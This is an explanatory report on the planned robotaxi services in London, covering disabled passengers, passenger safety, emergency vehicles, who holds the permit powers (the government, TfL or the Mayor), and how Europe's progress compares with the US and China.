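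In a survey by RNIB, a charity for blind and partially sighted people, some respondents looked forward to more spontaneous travel and an end to drivers refusing guide dogs. Others worried about finding the car, getting in safely, contacting support staff and walking from the drop-off point to the door. The charity has not given figures for either group. Its head of policy, Mike Wordingham, said that "the first few metres and the last few metres" matter as much as the ride. Better driving doesn't make those parts of the journey easier, and an app helps only if the passenger can follow its directions along a street full of parked cars.

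Vehicle design could replace some of the help a driver gives. Transport for All and the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers told the committee that the vehicles would need automatic ramps, points for securing wheelchairs and handholds that disabled people can reach. They wanted companies to involve disabled people in designing and testing the service, and said TfL had so far had little contact with disability groups about it. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability, had visited driverless-vehicle research labs in Bristol and was surprised by how little thought researchers there had given to getting a wheelchair into the vehicle.

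Some passengers will need a person's help however robotaxis are designed. They could keep using black cabs if enough remain, but one of RNIB's respondents warned that the disappearance of human-driven taxis "could be a huge problem". Lewis cites a prediction that London will have no black cabs by 2045 if their number keeps falling at the current rate. Such straight-line forecasts rarely come true, but robotaxis could speed up the decline by taking the passengers who are easier to serve.

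Robotaxis might also compete with black cabs for disabled customers. Hina Bokhari, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, cited claims that some operators abroad carry wheelchair users for free and said this could be a "massive threat" to black cabs, TaxiPoint reported. Free rides in accessible cars would benefit these passengers, though operators could later start charging.

Williams objects more fundamentally to companies using disabled people to promote the technology, and calls this the "disability diversion". Williams argues that the real problem is inaccessible public transport, which robotaxis make up for without fixing. This is persuasive as a criticism of public spending, but a private robotaxi service needn't take money from station lifts. Williams accepts that some people would still need taxis for the first or last part of a journey even if every station had a lift.

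Disabled pedestrians can't choose to avoid driverless cars. Wilk said that these cars often mistake wheelchairs for bikes, though he did not say which company's cars he meant. Wheelchairs and bikes move differently, so the software might misjudge where the person will go next. The mistake needn't cause a crash, since the car should avoid bikes too. RNIB wanted companies to show that their cars were safe around vulnerable pedestrians before any public pilot began.

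### Trouble inside the car

The committee said it "did not hear convincing proposals" for protecting passengers from assault or coercion, or for helping them in a medical emergency. A minicab driver can see a passenger collapse and head for a hospital, and may notice that a teenager is frightened of the person who booked the ride.

Companies can put cameras, microphones and a help button in the car and have staff respond from a control room. This works less well if each staff member looks after many cars, and it fails if the car loses its connection. Faults have temporarily trapped passengers in driverless cars in the US, according to Lewis. Constant monitoring would also record private conversations, and few Londoners trust robotaxi companies with their data.

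People outside may also find a robotaxi easier to stop. If it always brakes for pedestrians, someone who wants to harass the passenger only has to stand in front of it. A human driver would probably lock the doors and look for a way out.

Some people argue, however, that women may feel safer without a driver. This makes sense for a woman travelling alone, because the driver is the one stranger she can't avoid in a minicab. No survey of women in London on this point has surfaced. Men were keener than women to use robotaxis in YouGov's June poll, so if some women do feel safer without a driver, this has not made women as keen as men overall.

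Nobody has published figures for London comparing assaults per million trips with and without a driver, which would settle the matter. When TfL licensed the Wayve cars in August, Russell said the committee still had "many questions about the safeguarding of passengers" and did not expect TfL to consent to the cars running without a driver at this stage, according to the London Assembly.

### Fire engines and ambulances

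The evidence about emergency services is stronger, because San Francisco's firefighters kept records. By August 2023, cars run by Waymo and Cruise, a rival that has since closed, had disrupted the fire department's work in at least 74 known incidents, according to a Forbes report that Lewis cites. In one, a driverless car kept moving towards a fire and was about to run over the hoses. A firefighter shouted, banged on the bonnet and finally smashed a window to stop it. In another, a Waymo turned into the path of an emergency vehicle that had its lights and sirens on, and did not get out of the way.

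These cases are more than three years old and the software has improved since, but a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin in 2026. More cautious software can also make the problem worse, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop in front of a fire station.

Lewis found that neither TfL's January 2025 policy on automated vehicles nor its trial guidance covered access for emergency vehicles. In October the committee reported "disjointed interactions with emergency services" and recommended stronger arrangements between companies, the police and other emergency services.

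Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, told the June hearing that companies should have to report near-misses and other incidents as well as crashes. Such reports could cover ambulance delays, which crash figures don't include.

### BusinessLDN's case for speed

BusinessLDN, which represents large employers in London, made the fullest case for moving quickly. In *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*, Richardson (2026) warns that prolonged uncertainty and unnecessary restrictions could deter investment and lead companies to favour other cities. He thinks robotaxis are coming anyway, so London should focus on getting the most out of them. He expects them to help shift workers travel at night, improve connections in outer London and support jobs in maintenance, charging and software. techUK, a technology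 trade body, also urged approval.

The warning about investment is reasonable, but Richardson gives no example of a company that has left a city because of slow approval. These companies also badly want the London market, which should make them more patient there than elsewhere.

He agrees with critics that empty cars could add to congestion, that some passengers will always need a person's help and that companies might favour wealthier areas. He supports a phased start, "strong controls on empty vehicle mileage" and road pricing that reflects congestion. Charging robotaxis by the mile on busy streets, including when they are empty, would address Ableman's objection more directly than monitoring.

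One of Richardson's own examples supports the critics' concern about traffic. Citing Uber, he reports that in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis and human drivers work through the same app, the number of trips has risen while drivers' earnings have stayed broadly stable. That is good for drivers, but similar extra trips in London would add traffic if they replaced journeys by bus or on foot.

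The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen while the evidence is missing. BusinessLDN wants TfL to set clear criteria and a timetable so that companies can start on a small scale. The committee wants detailed plans for accessibility, passenger safety and emergencies before TfL consents to anything driverless. Both need TfL to publish its guidance on consent, but as of the committee's October report, TfL had not said when it would.

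## Who should decide: the government, Transport for London or the Mayor

TfL can stop a driverless taxi service from starting in London by refusing consent, but it can't withdraw the service's permit if problems arise later. This makes its guidance on consent, which is unpublished, especially important. The London Assembly's transport committee wants the government to hand control of the permits to TfL, but in June the government said it had no plans to.

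### Three powers and who holds them

| Power | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing minicabs | TfL | Cars with a licensed driver, including those in the Uber and Wayve service |
| Issuing APS permits | The DVSA, for the Transport Secretary | Driverless passenger services |
| Consenting to a permit | TfL | Whether a permit for a taxi-like service may cover London |

The London boroughs run most of the capital's streets, but they have less power than TfL over permits. The DVSA must consult any traffic authority that it thinks a permit would substantially affect. Connick, the DfT official, wrote in his June letter to the committee that both TfL and the boroughs had "a formal role to consider local impacts and suitability". But under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, only TfL can veto a taxi-like service in London. The DVSA could issue a permit even if a borough objected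 to dozens of empty cars waiting in its side streets.

The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, holds none of the three powers himself, but he chairs TfL's board and can give TfL directions, so he could make it refuse. The IWGB petition against driverless cars is therefore right that Khan and TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, "have the power to say no" to driverless taxis.

### What a refusal can and can't stop

TfL has six weeks to answer once the DVSA asks for its consent. A refusal ends the application, according to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits*, but TfL must give written reasons. If it misses the deadline or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

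TfL is largely free to choose its reasons, because the Act sets no criteria. The guidance suggests looking at local transport policy, the number of cars and what they do between trips. TfL doesn't need to assess whether the car can drive safely, because the VCA and the DVSA do that. The company has no specific right of appeal, although it could presumably challenge a refusal in court.

| What a company wants to do | Can TfL stop it by refusing consent? |
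|---|---|
| Test cars without passengers | No |
| Carry passengers with a licensed driver at the wheel | No, but the company needs minicab licences |
| Start a driverless taxi service | Yes |
| Start a driverless local bus service | Yes |
| Deliver food or shopping without a driver | No, because there are no passengers |
| Keep a driverless service running after complaints | No, the DVSA decides |

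*Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*, a Local Democracy Reporting Service article, reports that Lord pointed out the gap for deliveries. A driverless delivery van takes up at least as much road as a driverless taxi, so driverless traffic could grow even if TfL refused every robotaxi.

### Could TfL cap the fleet?

TfL has no explicit power to set a cap, but it could probably get one by using its consent carefully. Suppose a company wants 1,000 cars and TfL thinks London should start with 100:

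1. In early talks, which have no time limit, TfL warns the company that it would refuse 1,000.
2. The company applies for 100, TfL consents and the DVSA issues the permit.
3. The company later asks for 200 more. Under *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, the DVSA can't change the permit at the company's request unless TfL consents again.

This works only if the permit states the number of vehicles. The Act also allows a permit that just describes them, which might let a company add more cars of the same model without asking. TfL would have to insist on a number in the application.

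The cap would also apply to one company at a time. TfL could refuse any application that would take London's total above a certain level, but it would have to justify each refusal, and English courts expect public bodies to consider each case on its merits. TfL couldn't reduce a fleet it had already accepted.

Christina Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the committee that TfL can't attach conditions to a permit. "We have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street," she said, according to Wright.

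Companies' promises offer a partial way round this. The Transport Secretary may suspend or withdraw a permit if the company breaks an undertaking or doesn't meet an important expectation it set out in its application. For example, the Transport Secretary would have grounds to act if a company wrote that its cars would drive no more than 30 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger, and they drove 60. TfL could therefore ask companies to put such figures in their applications before it consents.

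But TfL couldn't make the minister act. It would only receive notice of the minister's plans and a chance to comment. In an urgent case, the minister could suspend the permit before hearing TfL's comments.

Some in the taxi trade wondered how TfL could limit the Uber and Wayve trial to 15 cars. TfL has said for years that it can't cap minicab numbers because it must license every car that meets the standards, as TaxiPoint's *London ‘robocab’ cap sparks awkward question* pointed out in August. The limit probably applies to modifications, since a company needs TfL's approval to modify a licensed minicab. On 28 September TfL said it had cleared modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, EconoTimes reported. If that is the legal basis, TfL could decline to clear a sixteenth modified car but still couldn't limit ordinary minicabs.

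### The transport committee's October report

On 22 May, the committee set out the aims of its investigation, which included working out what role the Mayor and TfL should play in licensing robotaxis, according to the London Assembly. The committee called for written evidence, rode in a Wayve car and used YouGov's poll of Londoners. It heard from robotaxi companies, the taxi and minicab trade, the DfT and experts on San Francisco and Oslo, both at hearings and in writing. Calderato and Danny Price, who is responsible for regulatory compliance at TfL, were due to appear on 14 July, according to the London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026).

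The committee published its report on 12 October with a press release headed *DfT v TfL* (London Assembly, 2026). Much of the report concerns what TfL should demand before it consents, including plans for road safety, disabled passengers, emergencies and data-sharing.

The committee recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits and set fleet limits once the full regulations take effect in 2027. It regards the present system as an interim arrangement for small trials. The London Assembly report argues that, while this system lasts, TfL must consider each application very carefully because it "only has this one consenting opportunity".

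In October 2025, the committee had already asked for a cap on vehicle numbers to help taxi and minicab drivers, in the London Assembly's *Cap vehicle numbers to support taxi and private hire industry* (2025).

The committee can't make the government act, and its timetable may be too optimistic. Under the Act, the Transport Secretary issues permits in England, and ministers can use regulations to share that job only with a traffic commissioner, an official who licenses bus and lorry operators. Letting TfL issue permits would therefore probably require changing the Act or using a power in some other law. Ministers could make a smaller change through regulations alone, for example by requiring the DVSA to review a permit whenever TfL asks.

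### The case for local control

Caroline Russell was already arguing during the committee's investigation that TfL "should have a licensing role". The fullest version of the case appeared in July in TaxiPoint's *Who should control London’s robocabs?*. Together with the committee's evidence, it amounts to this:

1. TfL already runs or regulates much of the transport that robotaxis would affect, including buses, minicabs, main roads and traffic signals.
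2. The effect of robotaxis on all this depends on how many there are and where they drive.
3. Nobody will know the full effect until the cars are in service.
4. TfL therefore needs to be able to change or stop a service after it starts.
5. The simplest way to achieve that is to let TfL issue the permits.

The first two points are hard to dispute, though they also support giving the boroughs more say. The third shows the biggest weakness of the current rules, which require TfL to predict a service's effects but give it no say once those effects are known. The first permits should last only 12 to 18 months, so a mistake needn't be permanent. But the rules on renewal don't mention TfL's consent, so it is unclear whether TfL would have to agree again.

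The last step is less convincing. TfL could have the power to suspend a service without taking over the whole permit system. Minicab licensing is also a poor model, because it has never let TfL limit the total number of cars.

Minicabs licensed by councils outside London can legally work in the city, and Lord warned that the same could happen with self-driving cars. The Act largely prevents this for driverless services, because a permit covers only the areas it names and every licensing authority where the service carries passengers must consent. The risk is greater for supervised cars, which a company might license as minicabs with another council and then use in London.

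Lord also wanted TfL to be able to recover the cost of enforcement. This is reasonable because the 2026 regulations don't set any permit fees, let alone give TfL a share.

Another argument for local control is that Scottish and Welsh ministers issue permits for taxi-like services in their own countries, even though London has more people than the two combined. Britain therefore already has more than one permit authority.

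### The case for one national system

In his letter, Connick defended national permits mainly on the grounds of consistency and expertise. Companies developing self-driving cars made similar points in the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), which summarises 169 responses to a consultation. Their reasons were:

- Existing licences don't suit cars without drivers. The Law Commissions noted that a car-club car that drives customers to their destination is hard to tell apart from a minicab.
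- Safety standards should be the same everywhere, and assessing them takes expertise.
- Companies can't build a different product for every place. "It is not feasible to design vehicles or software stacks for each city," one developer wrote.
- Local authorities keep their influence through consent.

The Law Commissions' example is a good reason to have a new kind of permit, but TfL could issue it as easily as the DVSA could. The argument about expertise is stronger against a small district council than against TfL, which already licenses more than 100,000 drivers.

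The need for common safety standards is the best reason for a national system. But that reason applies mainly to the car, which the VCA assesses separately from the service. A local limit of 500 cars, or a local ban on waiting outside schools, wouldn't require different software.

The two sides could therefore agree to let a national body approve the cars and the city decide how many there are and where they go. But some supporters of local control want more than that. Russell said TfL should have a say in "the rules around the way the vehicles work", and the committee wants TfL to set strict safety standards. Developers told the DfT they feared this kind of duplication, and local authorities told it they weren't sure who would assess how the cars behaved on live roads.

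Connick's point about consent is true only until the launch. London still has more influence than San Francisco did, because California's state agencies issued the permits there and the city could not veto them.

Neither the government nor TfL is neutral, because the government wants investment and jobs from the industry and TfL loses fares when passengers leave its buses. Connick wrote on 23 June that there were "no plans to change these roles", but that the government would keep the system under review as services grew.

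### What ministers, the Mayor and TfL said

Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic. When permit applications opened in May, the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, called self-driving vehicles a "transformative opportunity". The position of Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer, has been less clear. On 3 July, before Burnham took office, *‘Who’s it for?’* (Herbert, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Burnham's team wanted to slow the arrival of driverless cars in London to protect workers.

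Liz Kendall, then science and technology secretary, argued for pressing on. "We should be backing British companies in this technology," she said in a podcast, because Britain would otherwise end up relying on American ones (The Next Web, 2026). Her argument supports helping Wayve more than letting in Waymo, but the permit rules don't distinguish between them.

At the launch on 3 September, the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, welcomed the cars as "a large milestone for the future of transport in London". The Irish Times reported that Burnham had not stated a public position. In October, Wright said Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace, but thought the case for local control should appeal to Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, as a supporter of devolution. Burnham does not appear to have commented publicly on robotaxis since the launch.

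Khan has been cautious about the technology but doesn't oppose it. In a written answer published on 4 December 2025, he pledged to work with the taxi trade and unions to limit the effect on jobs, TaxiPoint reported. In June he told the Assembly that self-driving cars were a major opportunity and a challenge. According to EconoTimes, The Guardian reported on 1 November that he was lobbying for more powers for TfL. He raised the possibility of a cap because of congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, but the report gave no figure or timetable. His aims seem close to the committee's, though it isn't clear that he wants TfL to issue the permits.

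TfL had been defending its authority since the spring. In March, Lord told the committee that the DfT risked "cutting across London's devolution powers". In April, he told a conference in Manchester that robotaxis must not add to congestion, as Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital’s traffic* reported.

TfL also warned that no driverless vehicle met its minicab licensing standards. *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) presented this as a source of tension with the government's plans, but the standards don't apply to a service with an APS permit. Companies that could get a permit therefore didn't need a minicab licence.

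TfL licenses the Uber cars as minicabs, so it can keep its launch-day promise to monitor them and act at once if passengers are at risk. It couldn't make the same promise about a driverless service.

On 5 August, Russell said that TfL should not yet consent to driverless cars. She did not call in that statement for the supervised rides to stop, and she described TfL's approval of them as "not entirely unexpected", according to the London Assembly.

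### Who held up the driverless cars?

The government had promised robotaxi services by spring 2026. When they didn't arrive, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley spent two weeks talking to current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers, and concluded that the causes were wider and included infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall.

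The permit rules support his view that the lack of TfL guidelines wasn't the only problem. A company can apply to the DVSA without them, and TfL must answer within six weeks. Not having them could still put companies off, since an unexpected refusal would waste months of work. But the car also has to pass the VCA's assessment. No operator in London had completed that stage by early September, and guidance from TfL wouldn't have changed that.

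The government's timetable was also very tight. Companies couldn't apply until 15 May. Even if one had applied that day and the DVSA had immediately asked TfL for consent, TfL could have taken its full six weeks and answered on 25 June, after spring had ended. The DfT's consultation response describes the promise as one to introduce the permit scheme in spring 2026, which the government did.

Accounts differed on whether any company had applied to run a pilot. On 24 July the trade body techUK referred to "pilot applications now under consideration" that needed TfL's approval. Wright reported on 15 October that none of the three prospective operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied to the DVSA. techUK may have meant Uber and Wayve's request for minicab licences, which TfL approved less than two weeks later.

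TfL was still drafting its guidance in mid-October, and Wright expected it to cover matters such as fleet size and operating areas. Waymo said in its "Vision for London", published in September, that it was ready to work with the city "to earn its consent". Freenow and Baidu have been testing in Brent with safety operators since 28 July. They expect to carry the public in 2027 but haven't said whether those rides will be driverless.

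Since then, there have been no reports of a London permit application or of finished guidance from TfL. Even if the DVSA had asked TfL for consent on 5 December, TfL could have waited until 15 January to reply.

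## Is Europe cautious? The launch within the European debate

Outside Britain, much of the press treated the London launch as news about Europe. The Associated Press put "as Europe weighs more self-driving vehicles" in its headline. Its story, which Telangana Today ran in India, described Europe as more cautious than the US and China. The comparison rests on two facts and an inference:

1. American and Chinese companies run driverless taxis in several cities.
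2. European robotaxis still have safety drivers.
3. Europe is therefore more cautious.

The first point is true. The second was true on launch day but needed an exception a week later, when a driverless trial began in Zagreb. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because Europe could have few driverless cars for reasons other than caution, such as its companies lacking the technology or its cities preferring buses.

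### London's rules and the EU's

Britain left the EU in 2020, so the British government and TfL decided how the London cars could operate, and EU institutions had no role. The launch did not change what Uber may do in Paris or Munich. "Europe" in the AP headline therefore covers two separate debates, one about British permits and TfL's consent and the other about how the EU's 27 countries should coordinate their rules.

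Timing helped link the London launch to the European debate. Uber opened its interest list in London on 8 June, the same day EU transport ministers signed a declaration on testing self-driving vehicles. Katanich's *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*, written for Euronews, covered both events and listed London with Zagreb, Madrid and Munich as places where Europe was trying to catch up.

The British government also presents the UK as ahead of the EU. It signed a memorandum with Wayve to make the UK "Europe's first market for self-driving services", according to E&E News' *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services*. Ministers would therefore be unlikely to accept the AP's description of Europe as uniformly cautious.

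### How far ahead the US and China are

Katanich gives these fleet sizes for the largest companies as of June:

- **Waymo:** about 3,000 driverless taxis in a dozen American cities
- **Apollo Go (Baidu):** a similar number, in 27 Chinese cities and Dubai
- **Pony.ai:** about 1,700 vehicles, with a target of 3,500 by the end of 2026
- **WeRide:** about 1,000 vehicles

The International Energy Agency counted around 8,000 driverless taxis in the US and China after fleets more than doubled in 2025. London and Zagreb, where the public could pay for rides, had about 25 cars between them in early September, if the Zagreb fleet was still around ten:

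8,000 ÷ 25 = 320

Almost all of those 25 also had someone behind the wheel. The gap is too large to close by changing definitions, and it was growing. The US and China added more than 4,000 cars in 2025.

The consultancy BCG doesn't expect Europe to catch up soon. It forecasts 850,000 robotaxis in China by 2035, 350,000 in the US and 120,000 in Europe, so Europe would have about a third as many as the US despite having more people. Such forecasts are very uncertain. The International Energy Agency's global forecast ranges from 700,000 to three million.

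American authorities can be cautious too. New York's governor scaled back her plans for robotaxis in February, and California barred Waymo from freeways in November. The AP is in effect comparing Europe with the American and Chinese cities that have gone furthest with robotaxis.

### Zagreb, and four other cities

The Croatian company Verne opened Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb on 8 April, with nine cars that use software from China's Pony.ai. Rides had a promotional price of €1.99, and on 19 August they also became available in the Uber app. Popa (2026) explains in *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* that Pony.ai supplies the driving system, Verne owns and runs the fleet, and Uber deals with the customers. The cars still had a safety driver on board.

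On 10 September, Verne and Pony.ai announced rides with nobody behind the wheel on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. In *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, Popa (2026) called these the first such rides in Europe.

These rides are more limited than the headline suggests. *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (Sia, 2026) describes them as trials. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that only invited passengers can ride, that a remote team monitors the cars and that the trial runs under Croatia's rules for testing prototypes. Popa writes that passengers book through Uber, which could also be true if the app offers the rides only to invited passengers.

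By then the Zagreb fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres (about 124,000 miles) with its software in control. That distance is far too short to show whether the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The decision to remove the driver must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as tests and Pony.ai's driverless record in China.

Madrid was at an earlier stage. Spain issued a permit for testing there in September, Mejías Valencia reported for Reuters, and Uber said the permit was the first national approval in the EU for WeRide's car, the GXR. A Spanish company, AVOMO, will manage the fleet. In Munich, Uber and China's Momenta were testing on public streets, according to newmobility.news (2026). The German trade magazine Autohaus reported on 18 November that Uber was starting its Munich pilot.

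| City | Who runs the service | Safety driver aboard? | Does the public pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Uber, with Wayve's software | Yes | Yes |
| Zagreb, main service | Verne, with Pony.ai's software; Uber also takes bookings | Yes | Yes |
| Zagreb, airport route | The same companies | No | Unclear; invited riders only |
| Oslo | Ruter (public transport), with contractors | Yes in earlier trials; unclear now | Unclear |
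| Madrid | Uber, WeRide and AVOMO | Probably, while testing | No paid service reported |
| Munich | Uber, with Momenta's software | Probably, while testing | No paid service reported |

The use of safety drivers is weak evidence that Europe is unusually cautious. AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* notes that American and Chinese companies also used them in their early days. The article's statement that European regulations require a safety driver is too broad, because Croatia allowed the Zagreb trial without one and Germany passed a law in 2021 that lets vehicles drive themselves on approved routes under remote supervision.

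### What the ministers signed in June

The declaration of 8 June concerns testbeds that are to cross national borders. A testbed is an area or route where public authorities agree common conditions for trying out self-driving vehicles. According to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026), the countries will work out common principles for approvals and permits while also organising deployments, mainly in public transport, freight and logistics.

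Germany, France and Luxembourg prepared the draft declaration, according to electrive's *17 EU member states eye 'cross-border' autonomous driving tests*. The declaration counts robotaxis as a possible form of public transport, but it gives at least as much weight to lorries and buses.

Early reports listed 17 signatories, while the Commission lists 18, including Lithuania. Spain, Portugal, Slovakia and Norway had joined by 29 September, bringing the total to 22, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). Norway is outside the EU, so Britain could presumably ask to join too.

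The declaration is not binding. Each country still decides who may test on its roads, whether a safety driver must be present, who is liable after a crash and who may carry passengers for money. AFP reported that the testbed would let companies avoid seeking approval country by country. That is the aim, but immediately after the declaration, a company that wanted to drive from Luxembourg into France still needed permission from both countries.

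The Commission also planned to offer only €20 million for the digital infrastructure that self-driving vehicles use, or about €1.1 million for each of the first 18 countries if they shared it equally.

The ceremony gave driverless cars no new right to use European roads, although China Daily ran the story two days later under the headline *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026).

### The limit of 1,500 cars

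EU law matters more directly when a company wants to put a new vehicle on the market. Under a system called type approval, an authority in one member state checks a model against common rules, and the manufacturer can then sell it throughout the EU. Driverless vehicles have been eligible since 2022, but only under a scheme for small production runs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives the limit as 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year.

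The limit of 1,500 a year applies to each vehicle type, not to all driverless cars in the EU combined. Pony.ai and Verne want more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. With a single model, they could register 1,500 in the first year and the rest in the second. With two models, they could register them all in one year.

The limit also cannot explain why Europe has so few robotaxis now. It is more than 160 times the size of Verne's opening fleet in Zagreb, and that service runs on national permission anyway. The limit may still discourage investment, since a carmaker has less reason to design a driverless model for Europe if it can sell only 1,500 a year. If Waymo used only one type of vehicle, it would need two years' allowance to match its American fleet.

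In March 2026 the Commission lifted the limit for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. According to the regulation's preamble, technical and legal progress since 2022 has made "large-scale deployment" of fully automated vehicles possible. The Commission still started with car parks, which is probably the best evidence that the EU is being cautious.

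The order also had a technical reason, since international steering and braking rules already suited cars that park themselves and can also be driven normally. On 24 June a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems and amended about 90 older regulations to fit them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the new regulation, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, a standard close to Britain's.

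The EU, Britain, the US and China all backed the new regulation, so London's rules and the EU's overlap here. A company may be able to use much of the same safety evidence in both places. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the regulation on 30 July. The treaty gives them six months to object, so the regulation will probably not take effect before late January 2027.

Type approval covers the vehicle but does not give anyone the right to open a taxi service. National and local authorities decide which services can use the streets.

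### Cities and pending legislation

On 23 June the European Commission started a scheme for cities that want self-driving vehicles, including robotaxis, shuttles and shared cars. The Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative* (2026) sets a target of at least 100 vehicles in each participating city by 2030. Waymo already had ten times that many vehicles in San Francisco.

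The Commission wants the partnerships to be "EU-centric", with European carmakers and technology at their core, although foreign companies can take part. This conflicts somewhat with its wish to move faster, because the services in Zagreb, Madrid and Munich all use Chinese software, and cities that wait for a European supplier may start later. Wayve is European but no longer based in the EU, so it is unclear how much of a partnership it could supply.

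The main pending legislation is the Automotive Omnibus, a bill to simplify vehicle rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles* cites automated driving and software updates as reasons to change type approval. In April, Table.Media's *Automotive package* (2026) reported that the Parliament planned to vote in late November. No result had been reported by early December. Even if the Parliament votes in favour, the member states' governments must also agree before the law changes.

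### Rules, technology or choice?

The usual explanation for Europe's small fleets is its rules. BOL News' *London could soon get its first robotaxis* attributes the delay to "stricter regulations", and Katanich describes a patchwork of permits, approval procedures and data requirements. A company that wins permission in Croatia gains a market of fewer than four million people, about a tenth as many as California's permits cover.

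Rules also vary within the US, where states decide much of what driverless cars may do. Germany has more than twice California's population and has had a national law on driverless cars since 2021, yet Uber was only starting its Munich pilot in November 2026. This suggests that slow legislation is not the main obstacle to driverless taxis.

German companies' difficulties help to explain this. In July, Euronews' *Unternehmen stoßen auf Hürden beim Robotaxi-Start in Europa* (2026) reported that BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz were still struggling with robotaxi fleets, unlike Chinese companies. A permissive law has little effect if no company has a vehicle ready to operate under it. In Zagreb, where a company had working software, the first driverless rides took place about five months after the paid service opened.

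Slow technology therefore seems the best explanation for the years before 2026, when few companies had a finished system to bring to Europe. That explanation is getting weaker as Chinese and American companies arrive, so permits will probably matter more from now on. The two causes are also hard to separate, because companies may have delayed coming to Europe partly because of its rules.

The third possibility is that Europe wanted shuttles and buses more than robotaxis. Brener told Fortune (2025) that in Europe "cities are built around strong public transportation systems", and that much of the investment therefore goes into shuttles and buses. Flaherty (2025), in *Hands off*, lists projects from the previous ten years in places including Paris, Hamburg, Barcelona and Dunfermline.

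Oslo belongs to this tradition. It took part in ULTIMO, an EU-funded project with partners in seven EU countries, Norway and Switzerland. According to the European Commission, the project aimed to make shared vehicles economically sustainable by adjusting their routes to passengers' requests. A count of robotaxis leaves out this kind of work, so Oslo would look inactive even if its shuttles were doing what the city wanted.

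Local authorities and companies also disagree about where self-driving vehicles should operate. Hervé de Tréglodé, a French specialist in self-driving transport, told AFP that companies aim for profitable city centres, while authorities would prefer them to serve suburbs and rural areas with poor connections, Travel Tomorrow reported. An authority that turns down a city-centre fleet for this reason may still be willing to take risks with the technology elsewhere.

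Choice can't explain everything, though. The Commission itself writes that Europe "continues to lag behind" its competitors, and the Commission's cities scheme explicitly includes robotaxis. The preference for shuttles also partly reflected caution. Flaherty points out that developers could try them on private land first, which limited the danger to the public.

None of these explanations fits London well. The law has allowed driverless permits since May, the main company is local, and robotaxis have been under consideration there for years. Yet no company was known to have applied for a permit by mid-October.

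### "Faster than expected"

Two weeks after the AP story, Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulators were embracing the technology faster than expected. It described a "wave of approvals" across the EU. Its main examples were Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system and driverless lorries that run between warehouses of the supermarket chain Lidl.

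Neither example is a robotaxi, but the lorries are good evidence that some regulators will accept vehicles without drivers, and freight is one of the June declaration's main subjects. Tesla's system is much weaker evidence because, despite its name, the version on sale in Europe is driver assistance. LRT (2026), Lithuania's public broadcaster, places it at level two, where the driver must keep watching the road.

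One country's approval of a self-driving system can lead to approval in others. After the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, certified Tesla's system, other countries could recognise that certificate. Lithuania did so, and Estonia followed on 29 May, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. Belgium's Flemish region first authorised about 5,000 kilometres of tests.

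EU-wide recognition is harder to get. It takes 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving software just landed in its second European country*. Officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had doubts about the Tesla software's speeding and its performance on icy roads. Lithuanian and Swedish regulators thus reached different views of the same software, which makes it hard to call Europe either cautious or keen.

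The AP and Euronews can both be right, because the AP compared the number of places with driverless taxis, while Euronews looked at how quickly regulators were approving automation of any kind. Europe can be far behind and still be speeding up. But it would have to add thousands of robotaxis a year to stop falling further behind, and nothing regulators had approved by September came close to that.

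### Who spoke up, and who mentioned London

Industry wanted common rules. Marcus Bollig, managing director of the German carmakers' association VDA, welcomed the declaration and called for countries to recognise each other's approvals. He said Europe "cannot afford regulatory island solutions". Germany's transport minister, Patrick Schnieder, stressed buses and freight, and called self-driving a "key future technology".

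Some politicians worried more about losing the industry. Clément Beaune, France's planning commissioner, criticised the EU for "lagging behind", although France had no robotaxi trials scheduled in June, AFP reported. Pierfrancesco Maran, an Italian member of the European Parliament working on the Omnibus, argued that jobs and expertise will grow wherever companies test the vehicles, according to Newswav's *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*.

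Maran's argument is somewhat persuasive about engineering jobs, but Zagreb shows that a city can host the tests and still depend on software written in China. His argument also leaves out the driving jobs that London's unions want to protect.

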